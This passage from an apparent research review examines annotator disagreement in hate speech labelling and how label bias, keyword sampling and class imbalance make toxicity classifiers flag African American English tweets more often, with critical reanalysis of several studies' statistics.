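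*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* recommends asking annotators to label the same item twice, especially for subjective tasks. Annotators can reasonably disagree with one another on these tasks, but each should give the same answer when asked again. The check cannot detect a misunderstood label, because an annotator who takes "hate" to mean any nasty remark will do so both times. It can also overstate consistency if annotators remember their first answers.

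### Experts and amateurs

Waseem (2016) compared how feminist and antiracist activists and amateurs recruited without any selection labeled tweets that might be racist or sexist. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the study as finding that the amateurs were more likely to mislabel content as racist or sexist. *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics* (Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh, 2020) reports that classifiers trained on the activists' labels outperformed those trained on the amateurs' labels.

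"Mislabel" here means that the amateurs labeled a tweet differently from the activists, so the result depends on the activists being right. The activists know the subject better, but expert labels can also be biased. Goyal and colleagues cite a later study by Davidson and colleagues, in which a classifier trained on expert labels marked tweets in language typical of Black Americans as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets in language typical of white Americans.

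Experts also disagree. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) cites a kappa of only 0.46 between two professional moderators who judged comments. Eighteen research assistants trained on a detailed manual reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.23 on the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Hate speech was rare in these posts, which lowers kappa, and a version of kappa that corrects for rarity gave 0.67.

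### Beliefs and stereotypes

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied what explains such differences. They had 641 Americans rate how offensive and racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing but insulted no group. The participants then answered questionnaires about their politics and beliefs, including an established scale of racist beliefs. The table shows correlations between these answers and the average ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

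| Annotator's trait | Anti-Black posts rated racist | African American English posts rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | not significant |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | not significant | not significant |
| Belief in unrestricted speech | −0.47 | not significant | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
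| Traditional values | −0.24 | not significant | 0.25 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Participants' racist beliefs thus account for about a third of the variation in ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were, but for less than 1% on the posts in African American English. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts more offensive than white participants did, at 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5. Race accounts for only about 1% of the variation in these offensiveness ratings, while racist beliefs account for 26%. On the posts in African American English, Black and white participants did not differ significantly.

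Averaging each person's ratings over five posts evens out momentary lapses, so the correlations are larger than they would be for single labels. Sap and colleagues also ran a study closer to ordinary annotation, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post. The associations were mostly in the same direction but weaker. A one standard deviation difference in racist beliefs was associated with a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation in ratings of anti-Black posts. Conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more racist, especially when the posts contained a reclaimed slur.

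Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with the scores of Perspective, a widely used commercial program that detects toxic comments. On anti-Black posts, the program's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference just missed statistical significance, and they call the comparison a pilot.

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) examined how annotators' views of a social group relate to their labels for posts about it. The 857 American participants rated eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims, liberals and women, for warmth and competence on a scale of 1 to 8. They then decided whether each of 56 Gab posts, seven about each group, was hate speech. For every extra point of competence that participants gave a group,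 they marked 3% more of the posts about it as hate, and their odds of disagreeing with others about those posts were 25% lower. Warmth made no significant difference.

A 3% increase per point is small. Someone who marks four of the seven posts about a group would mark about 4.1 after a one-point increase and 4.9 after the full seven-point increase. The corpus's original annotators had disagreed about these posts, so stereotypes could probably affect their labels more than those of ordinary posts.

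The trained annotators of the Gab corpus had not filled in a questionnaire, so the researchers estimated stereotypes from language. They used a model built from Wikipedia articles to measure how close the word for each group lies to words for warmth and competence. The trained annotators disagreed more about posts that mention groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent by this measure, just as the novices had disagreed more about groups they rated less competent. But the trained annotators were less likely to mark posts as hate when they mentioned groups stereotyped as competent, whereas the novices had been more likely to. The researchers suggest that trained annotators look for the usual targets of hate speech.

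They then trained BERT on the corpus 100 times, each time on a different random sample of posts. It wrongly flagged more harmless posts, and missed more hateful ones, when the post mentioned a group presented as cold or incompetent. This fits the idea that classifiers learn annotators' stereotypes, but the evidence is indirect. People on Gab write different things about Muslims than about Buddhists, and posts about some groups may be harder to judge. A direct test would train classifiers on labels from people with known, differing stereotypes, but 56 posts are far too few for that.

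### Race and sexual identity

Goyal and colleagues ran the largest comparison of labels across identity groups. They took 25,500 comments from the Civil Comments collection, two thirds of them chosen for mentioning African Americans or LGBTQ people. Five raters from each of three American pools labelled every comment, giving 382,500 annotations. One pool consisted of African Americans, one of LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither.

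The average differences between the pools were small. The odds that a control rater called a comment more toxic were 0.957 times those of an LGBTQ rater. If LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, control raters would call about 19.3% toxic. The difference between the control and African American pools was not significant. For insults, control raters were slightly stricter than African American raters and slightly more lenient than LGBTQ raters. The largest difference was for threats, where control raters' odds were 0.714 times those of African American raters, but threats are rare.

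Averages can hide disagreements that cancel out. On 12% of comments, the control pool's mean toxicity rating differed from each of the other pools' means by at least one point on a four-point scale, and it was higher about as often as lower. One comment complained that a news story had left out that the killer was black and the victims were white. All five African American raters found it toxic, and none of the control raters did. For "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family", four of five control raters chose "toxic" and no LGBTQ rater did.

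Panels of five also differ by chance. Suppose 40% of people would call a comment toxic and the rest would not, answers that are two points apart on this scale. Two panels of five from the same population would then have means at least one point apart about one time in ten. Goyal and colleagues did not collect labels from a second control panel, so it is unknown how much of the 12% comes from identity. They point out that 71% of the disputed comments mention an identity, compared with about 50% of those on which the pools had the same average. But 71% is not much above the two thirds of all comments that mentioned one of the two groups by design, and comments on which two panels have identical means are mostly bland.

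*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (Ostrowicki and Plisiecki, 2026) analyses 44,813 annotation records for comments aimed at people of colour. The records come from Measuring Hate Speech, a University of California, Berkeley dataset in which thousands of American crowd workers rated comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The paper's model predicts a comment's hate score from its wording, and lets the relation between wording and score differ between white annotators and annotators of colour.

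The wording predicted about two thirds of the variation in scores. Letting the relation between wording and score differ by annotators' race explained 1.9% of the remaining variation, or about 0.65% of the total. White annotators' scores were on average 0.04 higher on a scale from about −8 to 6. High scores were more associated with open talk of attack and killing among white annotators, and with wording that depends on context among annotators of colour. The effect size held up when the researchers changed the word representations, but the themes did not, so the researchers treat the themes as exploratory.

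Even the small effect is hard to interpret. The hate score comes from a statistical model that estimates each comment's severity and adjusts for how harsh or lenient each rater tends to be. If one group were consistently harsher, this adjustment would have removed much of the difference before the analysis. And if each comment has a single score, as is normally the case for severity estimates, everyone who rated the same comment has the same score in the data. The race effect would then mainly reflect which comments each group received. The analysis also treats the records as independent, although each comment and each annotator appears in several records, which makes small effects look more certain than they are.

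### Training a classifier for each group

Differences between annotators affect the public mostly through the classifiers trained on their labels. To measure this effect, researchers divide the annotators into groups, train one classifier on each group's labels for the same texts, and test every classifier on every group's labels. If the groups have different standards, each classifier should match its own group's labels best.

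Al Kuwatly and colleagues did this with Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had checked for personal attacks. For every comparison, they used comments that at least six people from each group had labelled. They trained 20 classifiers per group, with a new random draw of six annotators each time, and averaged the F1 scores.

| Trained on labels from | F1 on own group's labels | F1 on the other group's labels |
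|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.814 | 0.818 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| People with a high school education or less | 0.885 | 0.861 |
| People with more education | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| People under 30 | 0.853 | 0.833 |
| People over 30 | 0.870 | 0.858 |
| Men | 0.850 | 0.855 |
| Women | 0.859 | 0.846 |

The classifiers trained on men's and women's labels each did better than the other on their own group's labels, but only by 0.004. In each of the other three comparisons, one classifier did better on both groups' labels. For example, the classifier trained on native speakers' labels matched non-native speakers' labels better (0.818) than the classifier trained on non-native speakers' labels did (0.786). Differing standards would not produce that pattern. In the language and education comparisons, the better classifier detected more of the attacks in every test set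 and raised about as many false alarms as the other. The researchers conclude that native speakers recognise attacks more reliably. They also find significant effects of language, age and education, but their tests establish that the classifiers' scores differ, not that the groups mean different things by an attack.

Goyal and colleagues also trained a BERT classifier on each pool's labels, but tested the classifiers on outside datasets. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, the classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels had a ROC AUC of 0.792, compared with 0.746 for the control pool's classifier and 0.709 for the African American pool's. The order reversed on Civil Comments, where the LGBTQ pool's classifier scored 0.869, the control pool's 0.903 and the African American pool's 0.914.

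### Education and German comments

In a study from June 2026, classifiers seemed to learn different standards from annotators with low, medium and high formal education. Wilms, Stoll and Ziegele (2026), in *Investigating annotator bias in comment quality and incivility classification by formal education*, collected 13,677 German comments from news sites, social media and citizen participation projects, and recruited 681 crowd workers across the three education groups. Three people from each group judged whether a comment was enriching ("high-quality") and whether it was inappropriate ("uncivil"), and the majority set that group's label. The researchers also formed a mixed panel with one randomly chosen annotator from each group.

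| | Low | Medium | High | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality: alpha | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Quality: two annotators agree | 64.5% | 69.4% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| Incivility: alpha | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Incivility: two annotators agree | 77.7% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 80.4% |

Wilms and colleagues fine-tuned a German version of BERT on each group's labels and tested the resulting classifiers by 20-fold cross-validation. On comment quality, each classifier had accuracy and F1 above 0.9 on its own group's labels and did significantly worse on those of other groups. The researchers take this as a sign that people with different schooling judge comments differently.

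Scores above 0.9 are hard to reconcile with the table. With three annotators and two answers, 64.5% agreement between pairs means that the three split two to one on about 53% of comments. A classifier has only the text, so the best it can do is predict whether most of the group would call a comment enriching. If a share $p$ of the group gives the more popular answer, the majority of a random panel of three will match that answer with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$.

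Suppose that comments ranged evenly from those that nobody finds enriching to those that everybody does. Two annotators would then agree 67% of the time, close to the figures in the table, and this ideal classifier would match 81% of the majority labels. For the low-education group, the highest match rate consistent with the data is 86.5%, which would require every comment to divide the group 77 to 23. For the other two groups, the limit is about 91%, which would also require all comments to be equally divisive. These limits assume that annotators judged independently.

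Wilms and colleagues concede that the scores are probably inflated, and attribute this to cross-validation, because training on 95% of the data makes overfitting more likely. But overfitting normally lowers a classifier's score on comments it has not trained on. Leakage is a more likely cause, meaning that the classifier had trained on the labels it was tested on, for instance because the program kept training the same classifier from one fold to the next instead of starting a new one for each fold. This is a guess, since the article says that training and test data were strictly separate. The code is public, but privacy law restricts access to the annotations.

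The mixed panel gives another reason for doubt. If each level of education had its own standard, three people from different levels should agree noticeably less than three from the same level. On quality, pairs within a group agreed 67.8% of the time on average, and pairs in the mixed panel 67.4%. On incivility, the figures were 80.9% and 80.4%. An annotator's education therefore barely helps predict whom they will agree with. A classifier that had learned from the text should have done nearly as well on the other groups' labels as on its own group's, so a large gap suggests that something other than the text helped it.

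The incivility results are weaker still. Only 11% to 13% of comments had an uncivil majority label. The classifiers trained on the high-education and mixed labels scored an F1 of 0.0 on all test sets because they never marked a comment as uncivil. The researchers say they report macro-averaged F1, but a classifier that calls every comment civil would score about 0.47 on that measure, so the zeros must be F1 for the uncivil class alone. The low-education classifier scored 0.95 on its own group's labels and about 0.5 on the others. Yet by the published agreement figures, about three quarters of that group's uncivil labels were two-to-one votes, which three other annotators could easily have reversed.

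Wilms and colleagues also analysed the labels without using classifiers. Student assistants had coded 1,540 of the comments for features such as arguments, insults and proposed solutions, and the analysis related these features to each group's labels. A proposed solution multiplied the odds of a "high-quality" label by 2.6 in the low-education group, 6.7 in the medium group and 4.3 in the high group. Vulgar language raised the odds of an "uncivil" label in the medium and high groups but not in the low group. These differences could reflect different standards, but they could also reflect noisier labels from the low-education group, whose members agreed least with one another, because noise weakens every relation. Where the direction of an effect differed, the medium group differed from the other two. It rewarded polite greetings and marked down personal stories, while the others did the opposite.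 The medium group was also about five years younger than the others, though the analysis adjusted for age. The reported sample of 13,860 is exactly nine times 1,540, so the tests seem to count each comment nine times, which would make chance differences look significant.

### Consultants in intensive care

Annotators also disagree about data that contains no language. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) had 11 intensive-care consultants from one Glasgow hospital grade the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). The records held only numbers, such as heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen levels and drug doses, so misread slang or humour could not explain differences in the grades. The researchers trained one model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 on 2,600 records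 from another hospital dataset, half from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the hour before a patient died.

Pairs of models agreed poorly, with an average kappa of 0.255 and a range of −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed less about patients who were about to leave (Fleiss's kappa 0.174) than about those who were about to die (0.267). Some consultants' models would have discharged many more patients than others. The researchers conclude that there may be no "super expert" whose grades a hospital should simply adopt.

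The experiment has the same gap as the text studies. Each model had only sixty records in five grades to learn from, and when the researchers tested it on the grades it had learned from, F1 was only 0.50 to 0.77. Models that reproduce their own consultant's grades this poorly will differ from one another even if the consultants think alike. Comparing two models trained on different patients graded by the same consultant would show how large this effect is, but the study has no such pair. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to judgement and bias because the consultants were experienced and knew the task well.

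### Groups, individuals and instructions

In most of these studies, group membership predicts labels poorly and individual attitudes predict them better. Salminen and colleagues (cited by Al Kuwatly and colleagues) compared crowd workers from 50 countries and found that ratings of online hate varied by country but more by individual. Sap and colleagues' results on race and beliefs are consistent with this. Recruiting equal numbers from each demographic group may therefore change the labels little, unless the groups also differ in the beliefs that matter for the task.

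Instructions probably explain part of the remaining variation. Sang and Stanton collected 98 definitions of hate speech from laws, platforms and academic papers. The researchers they consulted sorted the elements of these definitions into eight kinds, including the speaker, the target, the content and the impact of the words. Annotators who get no definition have to choose among these, and sensible people can choose differently. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for personal impressions, and note that projects with detailed definitions may see less variation. Wilms and colleagues also kept their instructions open, asking whether a comment was "completely or partially enriching", and the openness of this question partly explains their low agreement.

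Giving annotators a definition does not by itself ensure that they agree. According to Sang and Stanton, *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* found that people who read Twitter's definition of hateful conduct moved their own opinions partway towards it, but their labels were still very unreliable, with an alpha of 0.29.

Small samples limit every comparison of groups. About 83 of the 641 people in Sap and colleagues' main study were Black, as were about 35 of the 173 in their other study. Sang and Stanton related age and personality to the judgements of 170 people, but on only one hateful post and one neutral one, so their findings may be specific to those two posts. Comparisons with more texts usually have only three to six annotators from each group per text, and panels that small differ considerably by chance. Separating group differences from individual ones would require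 at least two panels from each group and a second round of labels from the same people to measure their consistency, and none of these studies had both.

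## How classifier errors fall on different groups

Annotators' bias can affect a classifier's decisions in three steps. Annotators mark one group's harmless texts as abusive, the classifier learns to treat the group's wording as a sign of abuse, and it then flags the group's new posts more often than other people's. Most of the evidence concerns tweets in African American English. Few studies test all three steps. A classifier can flag one group's posts more often even when every label is correct, so it matters which steps a study measured and which it assumed.

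### Dialect and toxicity labels

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of tweets. Crowd workers sorted the 24,783 tweets in the Davidson collection into hate speech, offensive and neither, and the roughly 100,000 in the Founta collection into hateful, abusive, spam and none of these. Neither collection records the race of the people who wrote the tweets, so the researchers estimated each tweet's dialect with a program that Blodgett and colleagues built from 60 million tweets with known locations. The program learned which words are associated with which neighbourhoods in the US census, and gives a probability that a tweet is in African American English.

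In the Davidson collection, this probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive", so it accounts for about 18% of the variation in that label. In the Founta collection, it correlated at 0.35 with "abusive". Its correlations with hate speech were much weaker, at −0.06 in Davidson and 0.14 in Founta. To check whether a single word was responsible, the researchers left out the tweets containing each word in turn. The correlations held, except that the one with "hateful" fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing the variant of the n-word that many Black Americans use among themselves.

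They then trained a neural classifier on each collection and compared its errors across dialects. In this table, an error is a prediction that differs from the annotators' label.

| Training collection | Dialect | Accuracy | Other tweets wrongly called offensive or abusive | Other tweets wrongly called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% | 1.1% |
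| Davidson | White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| Founta | African American English | 81.4% | 26.0% | 4.2% |
| Founta | White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% | 30.5% |

The Davidson classifier is wrong about almost half of the few tweets in African American English that annotators labelled inoffensive. Judged by accuracy alone, it would still seem to serve speakers of African American English better than anyone else, because annotators labelled nearly all of their tweets offensive and the classifier does too.

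Sap and colleagues also ran both classifiers on tweets from outside the two collections, to see whether the pattern held for ordinary posts. The Davidson classifier gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. With the Founta classifier, the figures for "abusive" were 24.6% and 11.4%. On another set of tweets, from users who had stated their race in a survey, the ratio between Black and white users was about 1.5 instead of 2. The researchers assumed that tweets in one dialect are on average no more toxic than tweets in another, and say that testing this would take deep knowledge of the norms involved.

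None of this establishes that the labels are wrong. To test that, the researchers ran an experiment on 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was also told that its author was probably Black. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

| What workers learned | Offensive to you? | Could it offend anyone? |
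|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the author | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered the second answer, and race also lowered the first. Since the tweets were the same in every condition, how researchers collected them cannot explain the change. This result is the best evidence for the first step of the chain.

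It is less clear what the workers were responding to. Besides naming a dialect, the instructions explained that certain words, including the n-word variant, are harmless in African American English, and the examples in the race condition showed such a tweet by a Black author with the answer "not toxic". Workers may have learned something about the dialect, or they may have just followed the instructions. Some may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility the researchers raise. A few of the tweets were presumably abusive, and nobody checked whether workers became too lenient on those. The researchers also did not train a classifier on the new labels, so it is unknown how much of the gap in flagging would disappear.

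### Five collections of tweets

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested the later steps on more data. They trained the same simple classifier, which counts words and short phrases, on five labelled collections. They ran each version on samples drawn from the tweets of users whose language Blodgett's program had rated, on average, at least 80% Black-aligned (1.1 million tweets) or white-aligned (14.5 million tweets).

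| Training collection | Class | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

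The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy collection labeled 0.3% of white-aligned tweets and 0.1% of Black-aligned tweets as racist, the only case in which the white-aligned rate was higher. Most of the racist examples in that collection are anti-Muslim, so the classifier had few examples of other kinds of racism to learn from.

Different rates of word use may explain the gaps between the two groups. The n-word variant appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and a common insult for women appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets that all contained one of these words. Most gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets with the n-word variant, the Davidson classifier labeled 57.8% of the Black-aligned ones hate speech, against 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. But Black-aligned tweets containing the insult were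 still 2.7 times as likely as white-aligned ones to be labeled hate speech by the Founta classifier.

The Davidson classifier labels about 99% of tweets containing either of these two words as hateful or offensive, whichever group they come from. Over all tweets, it flags 22.2% of Black-aligned and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a gap of 13.8 points. By a rough estimate from the published figures, the difference in how often the groups use the two words accounts for at most 3.3 of those points, or about a quarter. The rest must come from other features of the tweets, which the researchers did not investigate. These may include other swear words and ordinary features of the dialect.

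The researchers had no correct labels for the outside tweets, so this design measures how often tweets are flagged rather than how often the classifiers are wrong. They treat equal flagging rates as the standard because they expected Black-aligned tweets to contain, if anything, less racist abuse.

### Race and gender together

Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022), in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, compared the labels themselves in the Davidson, Founta and HateXplain datasets. They estimated dialect with Blodgett's program and gender with a version of BERT trained on tweets by people who had stated their gender.

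| Collection | Dialect | Neutral | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | African American English | 2.8% | 93.2% | 4.0% |
| Davidson | Standard American English | 51.8% | 40.7% | 7.5% |
| Founta | African American English | 13.2% | 69.2% | 17.6% |
| Founta | Standard American English | 80.5% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| HateXplain | African American English | 45.6% | 39.1% | 15.3% |
| HateXplain | Standard American English | 38.3% | 26.7% | 35.0% |

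HateXplain is an exception, since its annotators judged a larger share of posts acceptable in African American English than in standard English. Some of its posts come from Gab, a platform known for its far-right users, which probably explains the many hateful posts in standard English. The association between dialect and label evidently depends a good deal on where the posts came from.

Among posts in African American English, the kind of label differed by the author's estimated gender. In the Founta collection, annotators marked 28% of the tweets that seemed to be by men as hateful, compared with 9% of those that seemed to be by women. They marked the women's tweets as offensive more often (69% against 54%). HateXplain shows the same pattern, but based on only about 250 posts for each gender. The gender estimates were also wrong for about one tweet in five.

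### Other causes of the same gap

A false positive rate that differs between groups is what biased labels would produce. Four other things could produce it as well.

The most serious problem is the way researchers collect tweets. Abuse is rare, so they usually search for words that often occur in it. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* points out that this misses abuse that uses other words and brings in harmless posts that happen to match. It also makes abuse appear more common. Founta and colleagues estimate that at most about 3% of tweets are abusive, whereas 83% of the Davidson collection is labelled hateful or offensive. The two definitions differ, but if the figures are taken at face value, the odds that a tweet is abusive are about 160 times as high in the collection as on Twitter.

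Such sampling can make a classifier unfair even when every label is correct. Suppose that 2% of the tweets containing some dialect word are offensive, and that researchers are 50 times as likely to collect an offensive tweet as a harmless one. For every 100 offensive tweets with the word, they collect 98 harmless ones, so 51% of the collected tweets with the word are offensive. Unless the rest of the tweet is informative, a classifier trained on this collection will flag the word every time, although 98% of the tweets containing it on Twitter are harmless. If another group's word is offensive 0.5% of the time, only 20% of the collected tweets with that word are offensive, and the classifier will not flag it. A difference of 1.5 percentage points on Twitter thus leads the classifier to always flag one group's word and never the other's. Something similar happened to a Google classifier that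 Dixon and colleagues tested, which gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man". The word "gay" was far more common in the toxic training examples than in the harmless ones.

A second cause is class imbalance, which often results from the sampling. When 93% of a group's training tweets are labeled "offensive", a classifier that is unsure about a tweet makes the fewest errors by guessing "offensive". This raises the group's false positive rate, but the classifier also misses fewer of its abusive tweets. The table in the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues shows this pattern, with classifiers wrongly passing white-aligned tweets about seven times as often. Biased labels would also produce it, so the error rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

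Errors in estimating dialect could make the measured gap between groups too small or too large. Random errors would mix the groups and shrink the gap. However, Blodgett's program infers dialect from words, and some of the words that point to African American English are also words that annotators mark as offensive, so a white user who swears a lot may end up in the Black-aligned group. The sampled groups may also really differ in how often they are abusive or in what they tweet about.

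The studies address these possibilities unevenly. Sap and colleagues used self-reported race instead of the dialect program's estimates, and the gap narrowed but did not disappear. Those estimates correlated at only 0.21 with self-reported race, partly because many Black Americans do not tweet in the dialect. Davidson and colleagues averaged over all of a user's tweets to reduce errors, and compared tweets with the same keyword to reduce real differences. Both teams also found the gap with the Founta collection, which combines a random sample of tweets with others found by keyword. Neither team trained a classifier on tweets collected entirely at random. Only the experiment on dialect information keeps the texts constant, and it measures annotators' labels rather than classifier flags.

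To address class imbalance, Maronikolakis and colleagues trained BERT on a subset of the Davidson collection with equal numbers of tweets in each dialect and from each gender. BERT marked 94.1% of the tweets in African American English as offensive before balancing and 95.1% after. The researchers suggest that biased annotation is the reason. However, the subset kept the original proportions of each label, so nearly all its tweets in the dialect were still labelled offensive, and the result would be the same if keyword sampling had caused that. Balancing did equalise the genders, but the share of tweets BERT classified as neutral fell from 34% for men and 28% for women to 25% for both.

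### Changing only the labels

To isolate the effect of labels, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) altered them and left the texts unchanged. It flipped some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, and in separate runs reduced the group's share of the training set. Flipping harmed fairness considerably more than under-representation did, even when it affected only 20% of the positives, and the harm appeared as a lower true positive rate for that group. In content moderation, the corresponding labeling error would be abuse by a group's members that annotators had labeled as acceptable.

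Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, studied how to use many biased labels together with a few better ones. Their data came from Civil Comments, whose annotators recorded whether a comment mentions any of 13 identity groups. They treated the human labels as clean. To produce the biased labels, they trained neural networks on half the comments, stopped training early, and used the networks to label the rest. Such networks tend to exaggerate the link between identity words and toxicity. The final training set had 878,620 comments with network labels and 46,232 with human labels.

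The experiments compared training on the clean labels alone, training on all the labels, and three methods that tell the model which source each label came from. Adding a final round of training on only the clean labels gave the best ROC AUC, about 94.9%, against 94.2% to 94.3% for training on the clean labels alone or on all the labels mixed together.

Adding the biased labels hardly changed fairness. One measure was how often the classifier scored a random harmless comment that mentions an identity group as more toxic than a random harmless comment that does not. Even treatment would give 50%. Every method gave between 67.7% and 68.2%, with clean human labels alone at the low end, so the biased labels added at most half a point to an existing gap of nearly 18 points.

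That is a weak test of label bias, though, since the network labels matched the human ones about 95% of the time. It also doesn't explain the large gap. The human annotators may have been biased, or harmless comments that mention religion or race may come from more heated arguments. When the researchers made the network labels slightly more accurate, the benefit of the final round fell from 0.6 to 0.1 points, and they warn that their results may depend heavily on the particular noise.

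Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in Civil Comments and four tabular datasets of census and credit records. They flipped labels either in the test set, leaving the classifier unchanged, or in the training set. They looked mainly at calibration, such as whether 30% of the comments that a classifier gives a 0.3 probability of being toxic are really toxic.

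Flipped test labels make a well-calibrated classifier look badly calibrated. If a classifier gives a set of comments a 0.10 probability of being toxic and 10% of them are, it is perfectly calibrated on those comments. After 10% of the labels are flipped at random, 18% of the comments are labeled toxic, and the classifier seems to underestimate toxicity. On census income data, mislabeling 10% of the test examples changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%. In every dataset, the smallest group's error changed by a larger percentage than the largest group's. The researchers attributed this to the smallest group having few examples. But the same rate of flips should shift a large and a small group's error about equally on average, so the difference probably reflects chance variation, or a lower starting error that makes a similar change a larger percentage.

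Group size has a clearer role when training labels are flipped. Uniform noise increases the amount of data a classifier needs, and a small group has less data to begin with. Adebayo and colleagues found significant changes for the smallest groups when only 5% of the training labels were wrong. Training methods designed for noisy labels did not remove the difference. On a set of images in which the smaller group made up 30% of the data, these methods protected the larger group until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but results for the smaller group worsened even at low noise. All these flips were uniform, so the experiment shows that unbiased errors can affect groups unequally, but it did not test annotators who make more errors on one group.

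### Fairness tests that use the same labels

Developers normally check for such problems by comparing error rates across groups on a test set, treating the annotators' labels as correct. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that popular fairness measures depend on true labels, and that researchers often acknowledge the labels might be biased but seldom measure the bias. If the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, some wrongful flags count as correct. In the dialect-word example, this made a false positive rate of 17% appear to be 7%.

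The same reasoning applies to the 46.3% false positive rate in the Davidson collection, which covers only tweets that annotators labelled harmless. Suppose annotators had wrongly marked 30% of the harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, and the classifier flags 95% of those. The actual false positive rate would then be $0.7 \times 46.3 + 0.3 \times 95$, or about 61%. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, conclude that such measured rates are lower bounds. This is right if the classifier flags mislabelled harmless tweets at least as often as correctly labelled ones, as we would expect if it has learned the annotators' mistake.

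*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) examines COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The paper calculates how the true gap between groups depends on the unknown label errors, and finds that for a range of plausible errors the true gap has the opposite sign from the measured one. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), a program had to outline part of a photograph of a face, and the researchers corrupted a growing share of the reference outlines. As that share rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the corrupted outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured against the correct ones. A developer who relied on the corrupted outlines would have thought the program was becoming fairer. The same arithmetic applies to text.

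Trying to close a gap between groups that label noise has distorted can do harm, as Wang and colleagues found when they required equal recall across groups with different amounts of noise.

### Removing dialect from the classifier

Xia and colleagues tried to repair the classifier without changing any labels. Theirs has three parts. An encoder turns the tweet into a list of numbers, one network predicts from those numbers whether the tweet is abusive, and an adversary predicts from the same numbers whether it is in African American English. After ordinary training, they alternate between improving the adversary and adjusting the other two parts with the loss

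$$\alpha L_{\text{abuse}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{dialect}},$$

where $L_{\text{abuse}}$ is the usual loss on the abuse label, and $L_{\text{dialect}}$ is smallest when the adversary can do no better than a guess of 0.5. They set $\alpha$ to 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding the dialect. With a larger value the classifier overfitted, and near zero it stopped detecting abuse.

The table gives false positive rates for the label "offensive" or "abusive" on tweets in African American English. The outside tweets come from Blodgett's corpus, and the researchers assumed they were all harmless.

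| Training collection | Test tweets | Ordinary classifier | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Founta | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | Outside | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson | Davidson | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | Outside | 23.7% | 24.3% |

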